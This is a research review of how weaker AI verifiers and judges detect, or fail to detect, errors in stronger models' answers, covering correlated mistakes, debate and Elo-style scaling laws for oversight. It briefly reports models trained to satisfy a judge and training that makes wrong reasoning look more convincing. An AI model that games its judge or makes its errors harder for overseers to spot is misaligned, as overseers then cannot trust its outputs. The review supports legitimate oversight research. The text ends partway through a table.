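Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama's wrong solutions and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval could multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 1/0.32 = 3.1 for Llama and 1/0.83 = 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. If an answer from Qwen3-32B had a 90% chance of being right, approval would raise that chance to at most about 92%.

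A rejection can still be informative. Suppose the verifier rejects 17% of the stronger model's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. A rejection then multiplies the odds of an error by 8.5, so an answer that had a 90% chance of being right now has about a 50% chance.

Fewer errors can get through even when the verifier's detection rate falls. If a weak target is wrong 40% of the time and the verifier catches 68% of its errors, 12.8% of all its answers are undetected errors. If a strong target is wrong 10% of the time and the verifier catches 17% of its errors, the figure is 8.3%. The operator is still better off with the stronger target, but the verifier catches errors in only 1.7% of all its answers, compared with 27.2% for the weak target.

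### Why strong models' errors are harder to catch

In one of the test problems, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination). The answer is 26/36.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also counted the odd sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Its later steps were all consistent with this mistake, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution, repeating the false claim that both numbers had to be odd.

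Qwen2.5-72B could have caught GPT-4o's error, since it had just solved the same problem while checking Llama. It seems to have followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the answer itself. But when Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the solution, its detection rate still fell as the targets got stronger.

The researchers attribute the decline in error detection to a change in the kinds of errors that models make. Weak models often make surface errors, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason coherently from it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the models that wrote the solutions got stronger. This supports the explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini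 may overlook surface errors in well-written solutions.

Some kinds of training may also hide errors without making them rarer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by following an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. When small "rater" models saw only the model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, they accepted some wrong ones. When they also saw the reasoning, they rejected 71.7% of these wrong answers before preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people or other models prefer. After that training, they rejected 60.2%. The researchers suggest that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers look more convincing.

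Verifiers can also repair a flawed argument without flagging the flaw. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examined proofs that verifiers had wrongly accepted. Sometimes the verifier repeated the flawed step as if it were valid. Other times it supplied a missing argument instead of treating the gap as an error. Both failures were common in all the models tested. They would be especially harmful when the target is strong, if its proofs need only small repairs.

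### Whether harder problems explain the decline

Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems, so verifiers might miss these mistakes because the problems are hard, not because the models are strong. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues compared detection rates only on problems that every target got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they picked one wrong solution from each target at random, and averaged the results over eight draws. The figures of 68% and 17% therefore refer to the same problems.

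Other results also suggest that difficulty isn't the main cause. For most verifiers, detection rates didn't consistently rise or fall with problem difficulty. Difficulty mainly affected false alarms. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

The control keeps only problems that even the strongest target sometimes gets wrong, and such problems are probably unusual. The answer key may be wrong for some of them, so a verifier that accepts the strong model's "error" may be right. The control also weights every problem equally, whether the target fails on it once in 64 attempts or every time, so the detection rate on the errors an operator would see in practice could differ.

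The targets differ in more than strength. Qwen3-32B comes from the same company as the verifier that missed so many of its errors, and the two models may make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes can't explain the whole pattern, because verifiers from other companies also caught fewer errors from stronger targets, but they may exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%.

Finally, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the verifier has become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. Verifiers accepted more of the strong targets' solutions, both correct and wrong, so leniency probably explains part of the decline in detection. If leniency explained the whole decline, a stricter threshold would restore the detection rate without causing more false alarms than before.

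*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides data that help separate the two. The study is mainly about models trained to satisfy a judge, but Wang also measured the judges before this training began. They judged answers from two small Qwen2.5 models, which solved 33% and 61% of a set of grade-school problems. For each pairing of judge and model, Wang set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

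| Judge | Errors caught, 0.5B target | Errors caught, 1.5B target | AUROC, 0.5B target | AUROC, 1.5B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 0.740 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0% | 46.1% | 0.762 | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.5% | 64.1% | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 78.2% | 0.885 | 0.873 |

All four judges caught fewer of the stronger target's errors even with the false alarm rate fixed at 20%, so leniency wasn't the only cause. Their detection rates fell by 6 to 11 points, much less than the fall from 68% to 17%, but the targets were also closer in ability. Every judge was at least as large as its target. The comparison also didn't hold the problems fixed, so the 1.5B model's errors may have come from harder problems.

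### How much a stronger verifier helps

Detection doesn't depend only on the capability gap, so a better verifier may not make up for a better target. On average, models that solve more problems are better verifiers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found this across 21 models, and Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship was almost linear when they averaged over all their problems. But the relationship changes with problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by how often the 15 models succeeded.

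On problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, verifiers that solved more problems were steadily better at judging solutions. The correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9.

On hard problems, where 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, a stronger verifier helped little. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and in the other two areas it hardly rose. Qwen3-32B solved many more of these problems than Qwen2.5-72B but was no better at judging solutions to them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best verifiers weren't good enough at such problems for their extra ability to matter.

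On easy problems, where 80% to 90% of attempts succeeded, verification improved steadily with the verifier's solving ability until the verifier could solve about 90% of them. Above that, small gains in solving went with large gains in verification. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. Spotting a subtle mistake in another model's solution seems to require more than the ability to solve the problem.

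Verifiers can do worse than chance on hard multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones at random, then rejects any answer that differs from its own. It rejects every correct answer and accepts the half of wrong answers that happen to match its own. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 50%)/2 = 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues saw balanced accuracy below 50% on the hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

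They used verifiers to filter each target's 64 solutions and measured how much the accuracy of the remaining solutions improved, comparing GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the targets got stronger because both verifiers caught so few of the strongest targets' errors that neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. For the strongest target on reasoning problems, both caught fewer than half of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o still had a slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

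Filtering helped weaker targets more. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

Verifiers that reason at length before answering also caught fewer errors as the targets got stronger. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Unlike the other verifiers, these two caught more errors on easier problems. In mathematics, the researchers found the same decline against stronger targets with the much larger Qwen3-235B. These tests checked whether the decline also occurs with more powerful verifiers, so they don't show how a weak reasoning model would do against a much stronger target.

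*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of checker affects accuracy. Small models answered each problem four times, and when the answers differed, a checker examined them and could overrule the majority. Compared with taking the majority answer, using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points on three benchmarks. When the small models checked their own answers, with the same prompt and the same candidate answers, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Besides being weaker, a model checking its own answers has the same misconceptions that it had when it wrote them, so a different model of equal strength might do better.

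### Results with newer models

The models in *Variation in Verification* are far behind the current frontier, but several studies from 2026 used newer ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to judge the answers of seven target models. The targets ranged from open models with 7–8 billion parameters to Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

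Their score averages the raters' accuracy across four groups of answers. Correct and wrong answers are separated, and each set is split by whether the rater had judged the answer correctly without seeing the reasoning. This keeps easily checked answers from dominating the result. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate targets tended to have some of the lowest scores, and the difference came mostly from wrong answers. As in the earlier experiments, small raters were worse at recognising the errors of stronger models. The raters had to give these verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead.

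Naik and colleagues compared four open models with two stronger ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at verifying the same AI-written proofs for olympiad-level problems, which human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest difference given how much the models differ in size. Most of the difference came from flawed proofs, which the open models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did. The rates at which the two groups rejected valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

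*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows the same leniency in a weaker verifier on more advanced proofs. The open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. GPT-5.5 was much better at finding errors, but partly because it was stricter.

The benchmark also compares proof writing with proof checking on a matched subset. GPT-5.5 scored 62.1 for writing proofs, GPT-5.2 scored 37.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 5.7. Their overall scores for checking were much closer, at 58.0, 58.6 and 48.5. Checking ability seems to vary less than solving ability across these models, which favors a weaker verifier. GPT-5.5's large lead at writing proofs gave it no overall advantage over GPT-5.2 at checking them.

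If the gap in knowledge is large enough, a checker's judgment may become misleading. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers marked as high-confidence were 7.1 points less accurate than the others.

Model-written checks aren't always lenient, however. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. A fluent explanation doesn't affect a program that tests for specific results, but the program can reject a valid solution that its writer didn't anticipate. The study didn't vary the capability gap, so it doesn't show whether such checks keep working as the models being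 checked improve.

Trained predictors may also hold up better than ordinary verifiers, as the small *Pinocchio* predictor's results on much stronger targets suggest.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

*Variation in Verification* measures what happens with particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted a formula that could be extended to larger gaps. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to defeat it, and they use the Elo formula from chess:

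P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, but only about 1% of the time if the opponent is 800 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill in one role in one game. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, based on people's votes. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with its general rating, and levels off when no further improvement is possible. The slope can differ between the two roles, so a 400-point gap in general rating can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in the game.

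An overseer facing a much stronger opponent might do better with intermediate steps. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then become trusted and oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each contest more even but also creates another chance to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favors overseers. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with the general rating, and let A be the number of points by which an overseer outrates an equally capable opponent. With a total gap of D points split into n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is D/n − A, and the formula becomes:

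P(chain succeeds) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

The table applies this to a general gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | No advantage (A = 0) | Overseer ahead by 400 | Overseer ahead by 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27.0% | 86.8% |

When neither role has an advantage, a single step is best and the overseer nearly always loses. More steps help only if the game favors the overseer, and then only up to a point. Engels and colleagues show that when the game strongly favors the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points. For a gap of 800 points, that is 4.6 steps.

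Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying gives 81%, but if they always fail together, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make the results better or worse.

When several overseers check the same answer, an error gets through only if all of them miss it, so dependence between their misses clearly hurts. If a verifier had an independent 17% chance of catching an error on each check, ten checks would catch 84% of errors. But if it catches the same 17% of errors every time, ten checks are no better than one. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of being missed, and argues that researchers should measure these chances on the target's own errors, because a verifier that is excellent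 on other errors can still miss these.

### Debate and honest mistakes

Engels and colleagues tested their theory on several games, including a debate. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the overseer, judged which side was right without seeing the source text. On three of four datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not better debaters. On the fourth, neither skill changed much with the general rating.

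From these results, the researchers estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps. This is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions, and the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue.

The debate results don't carry over directly to honest mistakes. A debater chooses its arguments to persuade the judge, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it. This should make honest mistakes easier to catch, but the judge in a debate also hears from an opponent with a reason to expose false claims, and an ordinary verifier has no such help. A single win rate also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. This distinction matters for honest targets that are usually right, because an overseer that rejects too many of their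 answers can be as unhelpful as one that accepts everything.

No published curve appears to show how the detection rate for honest mistakes changes with the capability gap. Zhou and colleagues fitted curves, but these relate a verifier's accuracy to its own problem-solving ability, averaged over all the targets. *Checking the Checkers*, from October 2026, still cites the drop from 0.68 to 0.17 that Zhou and colleagues reported as its evidence on stronger targets. Gorbett and Jana's analysis of cross-model perplexity and the capability gap doesn't provide that curve either, because none of their verifiers was weaker than its target.

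The gap between the target model and its verifier may not be enough to predict error detection. When both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B miss most of a strong target's errors, the target's strength matters more than the gap. A useful curve would need to include both the target's strength and the gap, and compare verifiers on the same problems at the same false alarm rate.

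## What if both models make the same mistake?

If the target and the verifier make the same mistake, the verifier approves the answer and nobody looks at it again. Models share mistakes more often than they would by chance, especially when both are strong. A much weaker model may share fewer of a strong model's mistakes, partly because more of its own are random, but those random mistakes also cause false alarms.

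### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each model wrongly accepts. If their mistakes are independent, both models accept a share p₁p₂ of the claims. If they tend to fail together, the share is larger. The covariance of the two kinds of mistake is the rate at which they occur together minus p₁p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

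share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to work out how many errors disagreement can expose. If the stronger model accepts a share p₂ of the false claims, the weaker one exposes this fraction of its errors:

share exposed = 1 − (share both accept) / p₂

The table applies the two formulas to several pairs of models.

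| Weaker model's error rate | Stronger model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept | Stronger model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.10 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.85% | 15% |

A correlation of 0.25 cuts the share of exposed errors from 90% to 57%. A checker with twice the error rate but a correlation of only 0.10 exposes slightly more, at 63%. In the last row, the stronger model improves and the correlation stays at 0.25. The same checker then exposes only 15% of the stronger model's errors, because the few that remain are mostly shared. In practice, the correlation may change as the stronger model improves.

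The formula applies to claims that a model can only accept or reject. On questions with more than two possible answers, both models may be wrong but give different answers, in which case their disagreement still reveals an error.

### Choosing a checker from another family

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true-or-false claims from five datasets. They read each model's judgment both from the probability it gave to "yes" and from a probe on its activations. The models leaned toward "yes", so the researchers adjusted the threshold so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

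With this adjustment, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their mistakes were at least as correlated as the outputs' mistakes (0.28 compared with 0.25), so reading activations didn't make the two checks more independent. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

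An operator might choose a verifier from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. In this experiment, the average correlation was 0.36 for probes on two models from the same family and 0.26 for probes on models from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

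About half of the joint acceptance comes from the p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how accurate the models are. Gorbett and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only the three families that had more than one model, since the other two models were less accurate than average. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one then reduced the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims and left the p₁p₂ part at about 5%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would therefore learn more by measuring the shared errors of a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

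All the models in this experiment judged the same fixed claims rather than each other's answers. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's answer. A verifier that reads a persuasive solution can adopt its mistake, as Qwen2.5-72B did with GPT-4o's solution about prime numbers.

### A minimum that needs no answer key

Measuring shared errors normally requires known answers, which are scarce when the target is stronger than its checkers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without them. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. Therefore:

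share of pairs where both models accept both claims ≤ share of false claims that both accept

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so we can tell without an answer key that both made an error. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so the models don't both contradict themselves.

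On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Counting contradictions alone gave lower limits of 2% to 11% for that share. The method can't give a useful upper limit, because without an answer key any claim that both models accept might be false. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, because they leave almost no contradictions to count, however many errors they share. And if a pair of claims meant to contradict each other is written carelessly, so that both are true, accepting both doesn't prove an error.

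The researchers also tried to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. A claim was more likely to be false if either probe's score was close to its threshold. This distinguished false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77, depending on the type of probe. Of the most suspicious tenth of the accepted claims, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. The method requires access to both models' activations.

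### Do mistakes become more alike as models improve?

To find out whether stronger models make more similar mistakes, researchers need a measure that doesn't rise just because the models are more accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

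Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. On questions with k options, and with the remaining probability spread evenly over the wrong ones:

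chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and completely certain of every answer. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If both are right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 6%, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.31. If both are still right on 70% but never give the same wrong answer, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13.

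Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

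They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge approved more answers from models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Similarity had a larger effect on small judges. Shared errors would produce these higher approval rates, but the rates alone don't show how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

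The evidence that models' mistakes are becoming more similar comes from multiple-choice questions and models of roughly equal accuracy. It suggests that strong models will miss more of one another's mistakes, but it doesn't show how much a weak model's mistakes overlap with a strong model's.

### Whether weaker judges add independent evidence

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares six strong frontier models (three versions of Gemini, plus GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five weaker open models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test where the preferred response is known. The frontier models were right 89% of the time on average, and the open models 66%.

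The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two versions of Gemini (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and an open one was only 0.07. This fits the trend Goel and colleagues found, and suggests that a strong model's errors may be less correlated with a weak checker's than with another strong model's.

Hossain and colleagues summarise a group of n judges by its effective number of independent votes:

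effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For the six frontier judges, whose average correlation was 0.44, this gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.88. Adding the five open judges raised the figure to 3.83.

However, adding inaccurate judges can raise the number of effective votes. A coin flip's errors aren't correlated with any judge's, so adding five coin flips to the six frontier judges would give 5.0 effective votes, more than adding the open models did. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On RewardBench, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time with all 11 judges, 90.0% with the six frontier judges, and 93.3% with just GPT, Claude and Grok.

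Putting the average accuracies and correlations into the shared-error formula gives a rough estimate of how many errors a single judge's disagreement would catch. An open judge would disagree with 57% of a frontier judge's wrong choices, but also with 33% of its right ones. A frontier judge from another company would disagree with 52% of the wrong choices and only 6% of the right ones. The weaker open judge would therefore catch slightly more errors but raise about five times as many false alarms.

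Weaker judges helped more where the capability gap was small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of judgments about safety, the frontier judges averaged 68% accuracy and the open judges 65%. A majority vote of the six frontier judges was 67.3% accurate, and adding the five open judges raised that to 71.3%.

Other groups of judges have similarly few effective votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers.

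### Mistakes that a model repeats every time

In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts at a graduate-level science question. Of those answers, 48% were wrong, so looking for disagreement between repeated attempts would have missed many errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. The paper counts these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore become a larger share of the total as models improve.

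When errors varied between samples, measuring how much the samples differed distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When the model repeated the same error across samples, the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. Probes on the model's own activations also did worse on these self-consistent errors.

A second model can help because it often doesn't make the same self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues tested five other models on the questions where Qwen2.5-7B made such errors. Depending on the model and dataset, the other model made the same self-consistent error on 5.4% to 28.7% of those questions. These figures understate the overlap because they leave out cases where the second model gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

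The researchers then had a second model read the target's answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the target:

combined score = (1 − λ) × target probe's score + λ × second model's probe score

They chose the weight λ on separate questions. The table shows the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Science questions | Trivia |
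|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.879 | 0.951 |

Both smaller models helped a little, and the one from a different family helped more. The large models helped much more. When the researchers varied λ, Qwen2.5-3B improved the result only up to a weight of about 0.6, so its probe alone seems to have been worse than the target's own. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker model can add information, but not that it can replace access to the target.

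The overlap isn't low for every kind of repeated error. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked questions about documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in a list at the end. A model that sees only the clause about reporting misuse of the trademarks can't know this, and may wrongly say that misuse of a similar name outside the list must also be reported.

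Without the definitions, 41% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on invented vocabulary recurred in all ten samples. It also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra, the more accurate model, missed. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 29%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.5, compared with 0.07 between frontier and open judges on RewardBench. The two models didn't necessarily choose the same wrong options, so comparing their answers might still expose some of these errors.

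The uncertainty of a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, barely predicted the errors on familiar words with new meanings (AUROC 0.54 for DeepSeek's errors and 0.52 for GPT-6 Astra's). The probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct option ranked the questions well across all the invented vocabulary (0.85 and 0.81), but this measure requires the answer key. Adding another model doesn't help much when every model lacks the same information, whereas supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%.

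### When a cheap judge is right and a larger one is wrong

A weaker checker can correct a stronger model only on cases where the checker is right and the stronger model is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks for such cases with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The researchers gave Jev and three general language models 5,003 grading decisions, such as rating a learner's essay on grammar. The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. The researchers expected models with such different designs to make different mistakes.

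On 84 selected errors about which Jev was especially confident, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and correct label. More expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time.

Shared mistakes limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy. In a cascade, Jev answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The cascade gains accuracy over that language model only on cases that Jev answers correctly and the language model would have gotten wrong. On each of the seven tests with graded ratings, the best cascade had at most 14 such cases. With the three original language models, cascades saved money but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the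 researchers used the test answers to choose the confidence threshold.

The 96% figure calls for some caution as evidence about weaker checkers because it measures how often larger models repeat a smaller judge's mistakes, not the reverse. Also, human raters disagreed on most of the selected cases that had several ratings, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion.

A second cheap model, Perplexity's Decider, did find errors that the language models missed. A cascade that passed cases from Decider to a language model was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model alone on learner essays, and 8.9 points more accurate on ratings of assistant replies. Decider's training data included ratings from the same source as the assistant replies, which may explain the gain on those replies but not the gain on essays.

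*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a case where a smaller judge did better than a larger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs to merge overlapping or touching intervals, in rounds that each built on the two best-scoring programs so far. Half of each score came from tests and half from a judge. The programs came to share a bug that joined intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The tests didn't cover this case.

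The larger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. In one run, 90 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests, and in another, 93 did. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 4 of 96 did.

Opus probably misunderstood the task in the same way. When Gozel asked each judge to write the program itself, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three. Haiku was therefore the stronger judge on this task, although it is smaller and weaker overall.

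Gozel then had Opus solve each task first and accept only programs that matched its solution. On the interval task, this eliminated the problem in both runs because Opus's solution was correct. On a second task, reading lengths of time from text, its solution was wrong, and the number of bad programs that scored highly rose from 37 and 41 in the original runs to 50 and 75.

The study can't show how often a smaller judge is the better choice, because it had only four tasks and one run with Haiku as the original kind of judge, and the two judges graded different programs. But having each judge attempt the tasks first took only 12 requests per judge, and the results matched where the judges later failed.

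## Can a weaker checker be helped to catch more?

A weaker verifier can catch considerably more of the target's errors with help, but only if it can use that help. A critic that comments on the target's answer can point the verifier to errors it would have missed. Questioning the target can separate its more reliable answers from the rest, unless the verifier knows too little to ask useful questions. Pooling many weak verifiers works well for choosing the best of several answers, but there is less evidence that it helps judge a single answer.

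### Arguments from stronger models

In consultancy, a strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. Debate adds a second strong model that argues for a different answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with letting the judge answer without help.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose at random whether the consultant argued for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also beat unaided judging on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the comparison with unaided judging gave mixed results. So some of the benefit may have come from debaters passing on information the judge lacked, rather than from helping the judge check an answer using information it already had.

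Checking a target's honest answers is a different situation, because the verifier sees the whole question and the target argues for the answer it chose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate that fits it better:

1. The target writes an answer.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it.
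3. The target and the critic each argue their position over two rounds.
4. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is right.

In their version of consultancy, the target defends its own answer with no critic. In a third format, the judge sees only the question and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

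The table gives approximate error detection rates, calculated from the paper's error counts, each followed by the false alarm rate. Debate clearly beat consultancy only in the first three pairings.

| Target and critic (tasks solved alone) | Judge (tasks solved alone) | Answer only | With target's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
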